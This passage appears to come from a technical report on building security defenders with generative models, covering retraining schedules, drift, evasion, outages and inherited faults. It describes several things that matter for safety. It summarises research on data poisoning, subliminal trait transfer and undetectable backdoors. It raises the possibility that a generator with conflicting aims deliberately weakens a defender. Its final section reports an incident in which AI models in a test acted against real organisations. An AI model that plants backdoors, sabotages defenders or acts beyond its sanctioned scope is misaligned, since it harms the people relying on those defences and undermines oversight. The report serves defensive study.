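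A separate experiment suggests that the increase may be avoidable. The researchers introduced nine attack families one at a time and let the agents write rules as each arrived, and the false positive rate stayed at 1.6% throughout. However, recall on attacks kept out of rule-writing rose only from 16% to 30%, and the attackers did not adapt to the rules.

### A hardened network with no one responding

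Automated attackers have also become much better at breaking into computer networks. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on testing OpenAI models against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI says the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

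Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median as 15.4 hours and $168. The models began with access to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain a stored form of an administrator's password from the research division. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services and built their own tools.

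Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-defended company:

- The models had their safeguards against cyberattacks disabled.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.
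- A router configured by mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The result also provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

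The test of Zero Energy's defences shows that an attacker able to experiment for many hours no longer has to be an expensive human specialist. A test that gives attackers a few dozen attempts, or relies on volunteers working by hand, may therefore miss what a current model could achieve for a few hundred dollars. The Zero Energy test doesn't measure how well narrow defenders written by a frontier model work, because its defences weren't built that way.

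### Raising the cost and buying time

Few people expect a fixed filter to stop every attack, and Ball and colleagues proved that for some contrived models no fast filter can. People usually argue that a defender only needs to make attacks require too many resources or delay them until someone can respond.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. They could still get past every system they tested. A delay of several hours will put off a casual user and give a company more chances to notice repeated attempts.

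Partial protection can also compound over a long task. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process that requires many successful steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak works on nearly every step, so the steps are no longer independent and most of this protection disappears.

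Reuse also weakens the argument about effort, because an attacker who finds a bypass can keep using it until the defender changes. If an attacker spends 30 hours finding a bypass and shares it, and people use it 1,000 times before anyone repairs the filter, the search time averages less than two minutes per use.

Anthropic seems to have concluded that its current filters aren't strong enough for its newest models. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Holding back a release avoids immediate public misuse, but a company that already has to keep its website or payment system running doesn't have that option.

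For those companies, delaying an attacker is useful only if someone acts in the meantime. The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to monitor continuously for intrusions. Retraining as quickly as Sangfor does could limit reuse of a bypass to about a day, but only if staff notice the bypass, which the filter has passed as an ordinary message.

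## Deciding when to regenerate and what each update costs

Much of the delay in renewing a frozen defender comes from steps that depend on people or real events, such as noticing that the defender is failing. A faster generator doesn't shorten those steps, so they limit how often a team can usefully regenerate.

### The steps of an update

A full cycle has six steps:

1. The team notices a failure. It usually hears of a missed attack from a victim, from another defence, or from someone it pays to look.
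2. The team collects examples. A generator can write thousands of variations on an attack, but someone has to supply the real one and confirm that it is an attack.
3. The generator produces a new rule, training set or program, usually within minutes or hours.
4. Software tests the new version on old attacks and harmless inputs. A model can write many of these tests, but only real traffic reveals how often the new version flags ordinary users.
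5. A person reviews the result, the step that limits RuleForge's output at Amazon.
6. The team releases the new version, ideally to a few machines first, and waits to see whether anything breaks.

Collecting examples can be the most expensive step for a malware classifier, because an expert may have to inspect each program to label it. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to reduce this work. An expert labels a small number of new programs, chosen because they are expected to improve the classifier most. The classifier trains on these, then labels the programs it is most confident about, and the system retrains it on all the labeled programs. On Windows and Android malware, this performed about as well as having experts label every program, with up to 90% fewer manual labels.

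The method is riskier when attackers are trying to evade the classifier. If an attacker disguises a malicious program so well that the classifier labels it harmless with high confidence, the program can enter the next training set with that label.

### Ordinary change in the data

Many failures come from drift, which is when a defender's inputs gradually move away from its training data. This happens even when no one is trying to beat the defender, because companies adopt new software and malware developers add features.

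Canale measured its effect on 14 months of Windows programs. A classifier learned from the first three months, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless programs. Canale compared it with a version retrained every month:

| Month | Malware caught, fixed | Malware caught, retrained | False positive rate, fixed | False positive rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
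| January 2020 | 98.5% | 99.1% | 0.35% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 0.62% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 97.6% | 99.2% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 96.2% | 99.5% | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 96.2% | 99.5% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

In the last two months shown, retraining cut the share of missed malware from 3.8% to 0.5%. New malware families explain part of the gap. They grew from 1.3% of a month's malware to as much as 18%, and the classifier that wasn't retrained caught 70% to 96% of them, compared with 97% to 99% of familiar families. But the retrained version also flagged more harmless programs, about three times as many in July, so some of its advantage may come from a looser threshold.

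The fixed classifier's false positive rate exceeded its target much earlier. In February, the classifier flagged 0.62% of harmless programs instead of the planned 0.1%, even though its AUROC never fell below 0.9986. AUROC barely changes when all harmless programs score slightly higher, because most malware still scores above them, but more harmless programs cross a fixed threshold. A team should therefore track the share of inputs its defender flags, which requires no labels.

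Monthly retraining did not prevent the January rise, probably because neither the retrained version nor the fixed one had been trained on the programs that caused it. In February the retrained version caught less malware than the fixed one but produced about a twentieth as many false positives.

A change in harmless software can reduce a defender's accuracy more than new malware does. In another of Canale's tests, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with programming tools represented in its training data and 29.9% of those built with other tools. A company that switches tools may therefore need to update its defender even if attackers have changed nothing. Daily retraining probably helped Google's reverse-shell classifier in the same way, by exposing it to the company's own software.

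### Retraining only when the data changes

Retraining on a fixed schedule wastes effort in months when little changes and can be too slow in others. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tried retraining only when the data had changed. They used Android malware from five families, sorted each family's samples by date, split them into batches of 50, and trained classifiers to tell one family from another.

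Their best drift detector learns the region where most samples in one batch fall, then measures the proportion of the next batch that falls outside it. If that proportion changes by more than a set amount, the system retrains the classifier. Retraining requires labels, but detecting the change does not.

With a small neural network as the classifier, accuracy was 82% without retraining and 97% with retraining on every batch. Retraining only after drift was detected gave about 95% accuracy with 65% fewer retrainings. Two other drift detectors gave 94% to 95% accuracy with about 58% and 69% fewer retrainings.

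The experiment supports skipping many routine updates, but a real team may save less by doing so. The classifiers told two malware families apart, which is a different task from telling malware from harmless software. The researchers also tuned the classifiers on the test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Each retrained classifier was trained on the first 30 samples of a batch and tested on the next 20, so the schedule that retrained on every batch always had more recent labels than most security teams get.

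### Attackers who change on purpose

A drift detector looks for changes across many inputs, so it can easily miss one attacker who alters one program. Retraining on recent data may not help against that attacker either.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker that adds pieces of harmless apps to Android malware until a detector classifies it as harmless. The attacker receives only the detector's verdicts. It got 78.8% of the malware through within 20 queries, averaged over seven types of detector. The researchers then compared five ways of maintaining detectors over three years. The detection score in the table summarises F1 over that period on a scale of 0 to 100. The attacker in the table has full access to the detector.

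| Maintenance | Detection score | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates on recent programs | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Initial training on disguised malware, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Initial training on disguised malware, then monthly updates on recent programs | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates on both recent programs and disguised malware | 49.0 | 0.6% |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that adapting to drift and resisting evasion are "largely orthogonal". Ordinary updates nearly doubled the detection score but did almost nothing to stop the attacker. Applying the same updates to a detector trained to resist disguised malware raised attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. Only updates containing both ordinary examples and disguised malware did well on both measures.

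The 0.6% figure is optimistic because the attacker learned its methods against the original detector and never adapted them to the updates. The protection was also specific to the disguises used in training. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same set of modifications as the defender's training data, and 91.3% of the time when the attacker had twice as many. A team therefore needs new evasive examples whenever attackers gain a new technique, even if the overall data looks stable.

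### Twenty firewall updates in two days

In December 2025, companies had to update a defence quickly while attackers were trying to evade it. Researchers had found a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, that let an attacker run code on a server by sending it one specially written request. The flaw, known as React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.

Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes how the hosting company responded. Vercel and other large providers had firewall rules in place before the public announcement, but a firewall has to recognise a malicious request without running it, so attackers could try to disguise the request. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new technique that got past its rules. It received 156 reports from 116 researchers and validated 38, which covered 20 distinct techniques and cost the company $1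 million. Because the valid reports overlapped, several researchers probably found the same techniques independently, which suggests that criminals could have found them too.

For each report, staff reproduced the bypass, turned it into a test, changed the rules and deployed them worldwide. They released 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and the average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes. Vercel found AI models surprisingly useful for reproducing the reports, which often depended on subtle details, and for turning them into tests. It doesn't say that AI wrote the rules, so the case doesn't measure how well a generator writes them, but it gives a good idea of the pace a generator would have to match.

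Some repairs lasted longer than others. One bypass hid the attack by encoding its characters several times. A firewall that removed a fixed number of layers of encoding would miss an attack with one more, so Vercel made its firewall keep decoding until nothing was left to decode. A rule that matched only the submitted example would soon have needed another update.

Vercel also added a second defence inside the application to detect attacks that get through the firewall. It blocks the JavaScript feature the attack relies on and immediately alerts staff, and it covers 96% of traffic. Vercel could block the feature safely because it had found no legitimate application that used it, but most attacks rely on features that are harder to do without.

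### How long a defender stays open

A simple model can show how quickly a team has to work. Suppose an attacker takes *b* hours to find a bypass, and the team then takes *r* hours to notice and close it. The attacker starts again after each repair. The defender is closed for *b* hours, open for *r* hours, closed for *b* hours, and so on, so

share of time open = *r* ÷ (*b* + *r*).

Vercel's 20 updates in 48 hours average one every 2.4 hours. The table uses that as *b* and shows what happens if AI makes attackers ten times faster.

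| Time to notice and close a bypass | Share of time open, *b* = 2.4 hours | Share of time open, *b* = 14.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17% | 68% |
| 1 hour | 29% | 81% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 89% |
| 24 hours | 91% | 99% |

Exposure depends only on the ratio of *r* to *b*. If attackers become ten times faster, the team must also become ten times faster to keep exposure at 29%. It would have to notice and close each bypass in about six minutes, which leaves no time for careful human review. Running many automated attackers at once can also shorten *b*.

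*r* includes the time it takes to notice a bypass. If a team takes three days to notice each one, a defender that attackers can beat in 2.4 hours is open to attack 97% of the time, even if the generator writes the repair instantly.

The model assumes that the attacker stops searching while a bypass works. In practice, other people keep looking. If bypasses instead turn up at random, one every *b* hours on average, and each stays open for *r* hours, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is

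1 − e^(−*r*/*b*).

For *b* = 2.4 and *r* = 1, this is 34% instead of 29%. Both versions assume that every repair works and creates no new gap.

They also assume that *b* stays constant, which is probably too pessimistic for a single flaw. Most of Vercel's reports came in the first 24 hours, and later ones were fewer and more sophisticated. A million dollars in rewards also attracts more skilled attackers than most defenders face. In tests of Anthropic's latest chatbot filter, the only serious bypass took 30 hours to find. At that rate, a one-day repair leaves the defender open to attack 44% of the time, and a one-hour repair leaves it open 3% of the time.

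An open defender leads to harm only if someone uses the bypass. But at the peak of the React2Shell attacks, Vercel blocked 2.3 million attempts in 24 hours, or about 96,000 an hour. With that much automated activity, even half an hour can be long enough for serious damage.

Besides updating faster, a team can reduce exposure by making the defender harder to bypass, which increases *b*, or by fixing the underlying flaw, which makes the bypass useless. Vercel calls upgrading React the only true fix and says its firewall just gave customers more time to do it.

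### What an update can cost

Every update uses reviewers' time. Sangfor's updates each take two hours of human effort, so one every 2.4 hours would require 20 hours of work a day, enough for two or three people.

False positives can rise too, as they did after CAITLYN's update, and a team in a hurry is more likely to accept a broad rule. Vercel does not report how many legitimate requests its 20 updates blocked.

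An update can also undo earlier work, as the monthly updates did in McFadden and colleagues' experiment. Vercel guards against this by running the tests for all its validated reports whenever the firewall changes. A team that retrains a classifier can similarly test it on old bypasses and on harmless inputs that once caused false alarms.

The most visible harm from an update is an outage. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, uses a classifier to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The classifier reads a file that lists the features it uses to assess each request. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes so the classifier can keep up with new bots.

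This went wrong on November 18, 2025, when engineers changed the database's permissions and the query began to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The classifier normally used about 60 features, but the faulty file contained more than 200, the limit for the software that handles customers' traffic. The newer version of that software crashed, so visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which would have made customers' bot-blocking rules turn away many human visitors.

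The file spread quickly. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, found that many services relying on Cloudflare were returning errors within minutes. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the network recovered whenever a good file replaced a bad one. These intermittent failures led staff to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier file, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began.

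No AI model wrote the faulty file, and no attacker was involved. The same thing could happen to any defender that software regenerates and installs everywhere without a check. Three safeguards would have helped:

- **Checks on the generated file.** Cloudflare now plans to treat files from its own systems as cautiously as files from users. A simple check for size and duplicates would have rejected this one.
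- **Staged release with automatic rollback.** According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), new software already went to employees first and then to growing groups of customers, and the system withdrew it if something went wrong. Configuration changes, including the bot file, skipped those stages and could reach 90% of servers within seconds.
- **A safe way to fail.** The traffic software could have fallen back on settings already known to work. Cloudflare also concluded that it should have let requests through when the bot classifier failed. That makes sense for a bot filter but would be dangerous for DNA-order screening, and an attacker who knew about such a policy could try to crash the defender on purpose.

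Less than three weeks later, an urgent repair caused a second outage. Cloudflare was changing how its firewall reads requests to block attacks on the React2Shell vulnerability. Cyber Daily reports that while engineers were increasing the amount of data the firewall could hold from each request, they switched off an internal testing tool. Switching off the tool took effect across the whole network at once and triggered an old bug. About 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare failed for 25 minutes.

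Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually, monitors them and can roll them back automatically. Adding a 30-minute trial to a 30-minute repair, however, raises the share of time a defender is open from 17% to 29% when *b* is 2.4 hours. For most defenders, that increase is probably worth accepting to avoid a worldwide outage.

### Choosing when to update

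The evidence supports a different threshold for each kind of update:

| Update | When to make it | What to do before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | At a regular interval that reviewers can manage, such as monthly | Train on both recent data and evasive attacks, run all tests, review the result, release in stages |
| Triggered | When the share of flagged inputs leaves its normal range, a drift detector fires, the company adopts new software, or attackers gain a new technique | Label a sample of recent inputs to find the cause, then follow the scheduled procedure |
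| Emergency | When someone confirms a bypass that could cause serious harm before the next ordinary release | Test the repair on the bypass, old attacks and harmless traffic, have one person review it, release it to a small group with automatic rollback, and complete the full review afterwards |

Teams should classify few updates as emergencies. The day after deploying its first React2Shell rule, Cloudflare issued an emergency update that changed only the rule's description, according to its *WAF Release* (2025). The clearer description was useful, but a change like that can usually wait for a scheduled release.

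As updates become more frequent, the generator gradually becomes part of the live defence. A team can check for this by asking what would happen if the generator were unavailable for as long as a typical attack lasts. With monthly updates, the old defender would stay in service a little longer. But suppose a team uses the generator to close each bypass in half an hour, which keeps its exposure at 17%, and staff working alone would need a day. Without the generator, exposure would rise to 91%, so the team depends on it almost as much as if the generator judged every input.

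The generator also becomes part of operations if an attacker can influence the next version of the defender during the same attack, particularly when nobody reviews that version. Cloudflare's bot file changed every five minutes, too often for a person to check each version. A general model that rewrote a defender from live traffic at that rate would in effect be running the defence with a five-minute delay.

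## Looking for faults and backdoors inherited from the model

Keeping the general model out of operation protects it from attackers' text, but the defender still depends on the work the model did to build it, including any faults in that work. The team has to trust the model when it builds the defender instead of at every verdict. This gives the team time to check the defender, which doesn't change while people examine it.

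Inherited faults have three possible sources. The generator may lack information about an attack. An outsider may have poisoned the generator by planting false or malicious examples in its training data. Or the generator may have aims that conflict with the team's and deliberately weaken the defender.

Ordinary testing works best on accidental gaps. If a defender misses 5% of real attacks because its training data lacked them, testing it on a few hundred real attacks will almost certainly expose the problem. But a saboteur can confine the weakness to inputs that contain a secret phrase, which a random sample is unlikely to include. Such a flaw is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is called a trigger. A defender with a backdoor could catch all 3,000 test attacks, which normally indicates a miss rate below 0.1%, and still fail every time the saboteur used the phrase.

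### Gaps that several models share

A second model can fill the first one's gaps only if its own are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

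Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would have. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 4.9% of cases, so the second judge repeats roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes.

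The researchers also estimated how many independent judges a group is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*,

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

The correlation among the three frontier models was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but their errors were almost uncorrelated with the frontier models' errors (0.07). At those rates, a small model would repeat only about 45% of a frontier model's mistakes. A team looking for attacks that its generator missed may therefore learn more from a weaker, unrelated model than from a second frontier model, if someone has time to discard the bad suggestions.

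Taking a vote is a poor way to use several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models with the right answer were often outvoted. It is more useful to have a person examine the cases where the models disagree.

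None of these experiments involved asking models to write attacks, and the evidence from security is thinner and mixed. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that models with similar overall performance often disagree about whether a piece of code is vulnerable, which suggests that adding a second generator could help. But *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, reports some samples that every model misjudged, including the specialised ones.

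A judge may also be too lenient towards its own family of models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models and found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Simula's critic and RuleForge's judge both review work from their own family, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from another family's model would be.

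Shared gaps become more serious when many organisations build defenders with the same few models. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 unrelated rankings, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. With the language models, about 20% received none. Some were probably weak candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject, so the figure overstates the shared error. In security, the equivalent would be an attack that gets past every company whose defenders came from similar models.

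### Poison that passes through synthetic data

An attacker who can't reach a team's training data might still reach the data that the team's generator learned from, since much of it comes from the public web. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poison planted in such data would carry over to a second model trained on the first model's output.

Ordinary poisoning mostly did not pass from the model into the synthetic data it produced. The researchers poisoned 2% of the training examples for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Some of the poison taught a false fact or a biased opinion, and some installed a backdoor. The attacks often worked on that model, but when it answered ordinary questions to make synthetic data, usually fewer than 0.5% of its answers contained the poison, and never much more than 1%, because few people ask about the poisoned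 subjects. In a sample of 4.3 million questions from public datasets, at most 0.24% of any dataset concerned these subjects.

They then designed an attack whose content also appears in answers to unrelated questions. It put poison in up to 88% of the synthetic examples, and a version that hid the poison better put it in 14% to 58%. Models trained on this data showed the planted behaviour about as often as the original poisoned model did. When they trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's output, the effect of ordinary poisoning faded after the first generation, while that of the new attack held steady or grew stronger.

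A filter looked for sudden changes in how predictable the text was. It caught 87% of the examples from a crude version of the attack, but only 29% from a well-hidden one. It also flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

The reassuring result on ordinary poisoning may not apply to security teams, because it depends on asking the generator a wide range of questions. A team building a reverse-shell detector asks almost entirely about reverse shells. If someone had poisoned the generator's training data on that subject, even an ordinary attack might affect much of the team's dataset. Liang and colleagues did not test this case. However, the team's engineers are best able to recognise false examples when they concern their own subject.

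### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Data can also pass on a trait without containing any visible sign of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A "teacher" model, told to love owls, wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers began to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It happened mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model.

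Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internals can reproduce those numbers most easily by shifting in the same direction, which also gives it the preference. The same direction means something else in a different model.

The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. In one test, training raised the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%, but the share was only 13% once the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the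 training data. However, Cloud and colleagues found strong effects using OpenAI's training service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

A related attack does work across model families. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model wrote short answers to everyday requests while under instructions to favour a person, country or religion. The researchers removed every answer in which they could detect the bias. The remaining data from Google's Gemma 3 still passed the bias to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On a measure of favouring Ronald Reagan, a Llama model scored 74% and a Qwen model 96%. Both scored 0% when trained on clean data instead.

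None of the 11 data filters tested stopped the attack reliably. One filter was a language model that had a full description of the attack, and another had a model rewrite every answer. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the bias, but they did worse when the bias needed a password to activate it. In most tests, all the training examples came from the biased teacher. The effect depended on the proportion of such examples rather than their number, and it was much stronger when the requests allowed many different answers.

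None of these experiments used a classifier that counts short word sequences, so the following points about one are inferences. Such a classifier shares no base model with the generator and has no stored concepts that a subtle pattern could activate. Its only output is a score, so a hidden preference could affect it only by making certain words look more or less suspicious. The remaining risks would be wrong labels and words that appear too often in one class of training examples, and engineers can count both. Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern for filters built from language models, particularly if the filter and the generator share a base model.

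### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The most pessimistic result concerns a classifier that somebody else has trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The paper proves that the company could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find, meaning no test whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. The proof has two versions, which differ in what the bank can examine.

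In the first, the bank can only submit inputs and read the results. The company uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the unaltered model, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ. This works for any classifier. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Breaking RSA would not undo the result as long as another one-way function remained hard to reverse.

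The second version holds even if the bank receives all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random networks are hard to solve. The proof also covers far fewer models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that it applies only to networks with a single layer of random weights, and that one later extension to other networks depends on a form of code obfuscation that is still impractical.

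Both versions require a dishonest trainer, whereas a generator that supplies only data has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if a backdoor enters only through the labels on training examples, the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger could learn to recognise it in the same way.

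Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 positions, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

The defender still has to find examples of the trigger, which can be the hard part. When a trigger required several secret phrases to appear together, an existing search method found enough examples using only the model for up to eight phrases, but usually failed with ten. The proof also assumes that the training inputs resemble those on which the backdoor will operate. A generator that writes every input and label could break this assumption, so the result is reassuring about a team's own training but doesn't guarantee that a generator's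 data is safe.

A generator with bad aims could poison the training data just as an outsider could, and it may also write the training program, the tests or the specification. None of these studies documents a general model that sabotaged a defender on its own initiative. Even without knowing how likely such sabotage is, a team can guard against it by giving the generator as few of these tasks as possible. A second copy of the same model is a poor check because it might have the same aims.

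### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Many removal methods require the defender to know what to remove. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, presents a method that works only after someone has identified the trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead remove backdoors without first detecting them, which they compare to washing your hands without checking for germs.

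Suppose a program adds two numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result. It is right on most inputs, but a saboteur may have made it wrong on a few. To add 27 and 45 safely, pick a random number, say 60, and make three requests:

1. Add 60 to 27, which gives 87.
2. Subtract 60 from 45, which gives −15, or 85 when counting in hundreds.
3. Add 87 and 85, which gives 172, or 72.

The answer is correct. A fault planted on the pair 27 and 45 had no effect because the program never received that pair. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

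The method works because addition lets the team split one question into several random ones. The researchers proved similar results for classifiers and other models, but only where the true answers come close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the line between attacks and harmless commands has any of these structures. The basic method for linear functions with *n* input features also requires the suspect model to be 20*n* times as accurate as the answer the team wants. With 1,000 features, that is 20,000 times.

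As the researchers acknowledge, anyone with good labelled data can take the simpler option of discarding the suspect model and training a new one. This is expensive for a large language model, but retraining a small defender such as Google's reverse-shell classifier is cheap enough that removing a hidden backdoor is rarely worth the trouble.

### What inspection can establish

The table sets out what a team can and can't establish by examining each kind of artifact.

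| Artifact | What inspection can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | Exactly which inputs it matches | Attacks that no rule covers |
| Proved program | That it meets its specification on every input | Harmful behaviour that a weak specification allows |
| Dataset | The rate of wrong labels, repeated examples, and gaps against a known list of techniques | A slight bias spread over many examples |
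| Weights | Accuracy on the inputs tested, and sometimes a planted trait | A trigger known only to the trainer |

An exception planted in a rule has to appear in the rule's text, where a reviewer can question it. This helps less as the number of rules grows, because nobody can hold all 8,648 of Trident's malware rules in mind and notice what is missing.

Sampling is a good way to check a dataset's labels, but it can miss a small group of errors. If an engineer reads 300 examples chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the 3 ÷ *n* rule puts the share of wrong labels below about 1%. In a dataset of 20,000 commands, that could still leave about 200 wrong labels, which may be enough to teach a classifier that one particular tool is harmless. Engineers should therefore also list the words that appear almost only in examples labeled harmless and check whether each one belongs there.

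Methods for reading weights are improving. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from its weights alone, including traits that did not show in the model's output. Those traits were simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and the researchers weren't looking for a backdoor designed to resist inspection.

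### A checking procedure

These checks cost little compared with an undetected fault, and they fit around the acceptance tests that any synthetic dataset needs.

1. Keep a record of origin for each artifact. It should name the generator and its version, the prompts, the date and any outside documents the generator read, and include a digital fingerprint of the data. If a supplier later reports that a model was poisoned, the team can find every defender that came from it.

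2. Inspect the data before training, both by random sample and by technique. Adding real harmless inputs from the company's own logs also helps, since it lowers the proportion of data from any one generator.

3. Train the classifier in-house, with a training program and random numbers that the generator did not supply. This closes the routes that the 2022 proofs rely on. If the classifier has to start from a language model, choose one from a different family than the generator.

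4. Ask a second generator, as unlike the first as possible, to list attack types that the data lacks and to write a separate dataset. Train a second classifier on that, run both on recent traffic, and have a person examine the inputs on which they disagree.

5. Test on real attacks that neither generator could have learned about. Incidents from after both models' training ended are the best choice, because they can expose a gap that the two models share. Two classifiers with the same gap will agree on the missed attack, so the comparison in step 4 won't reveal it.

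## Isolating the generating model and its attack material

A model that can write realistic attacks for a training set can also write them for other purposes. Keeping it away from live traffic doesn't reduce this risk, which arises while the team is building the defender. During that time, the model and the attacks it has written are in the same development environment, where people and programs have access to both.

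The strongest generators can do far more than write examples. Help Net Security reports that the two OpenAI models that took over Zero Energy, the test network of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), were given only an objective. Few teams need a model that skilled to train a filter, but a team that uses one has to contain all of the model's capabilities.

"Offline" usually means that a team uses the generator before deployment, not at run time. A model that is offline in this sense can still have internet access while it writes attacks, so the team has to cut that connection separately.

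### A test with internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* shows that models with internet access can act outside a simulation. In July 2026, seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the attempts, a model acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 attempts, including nine of those 10.

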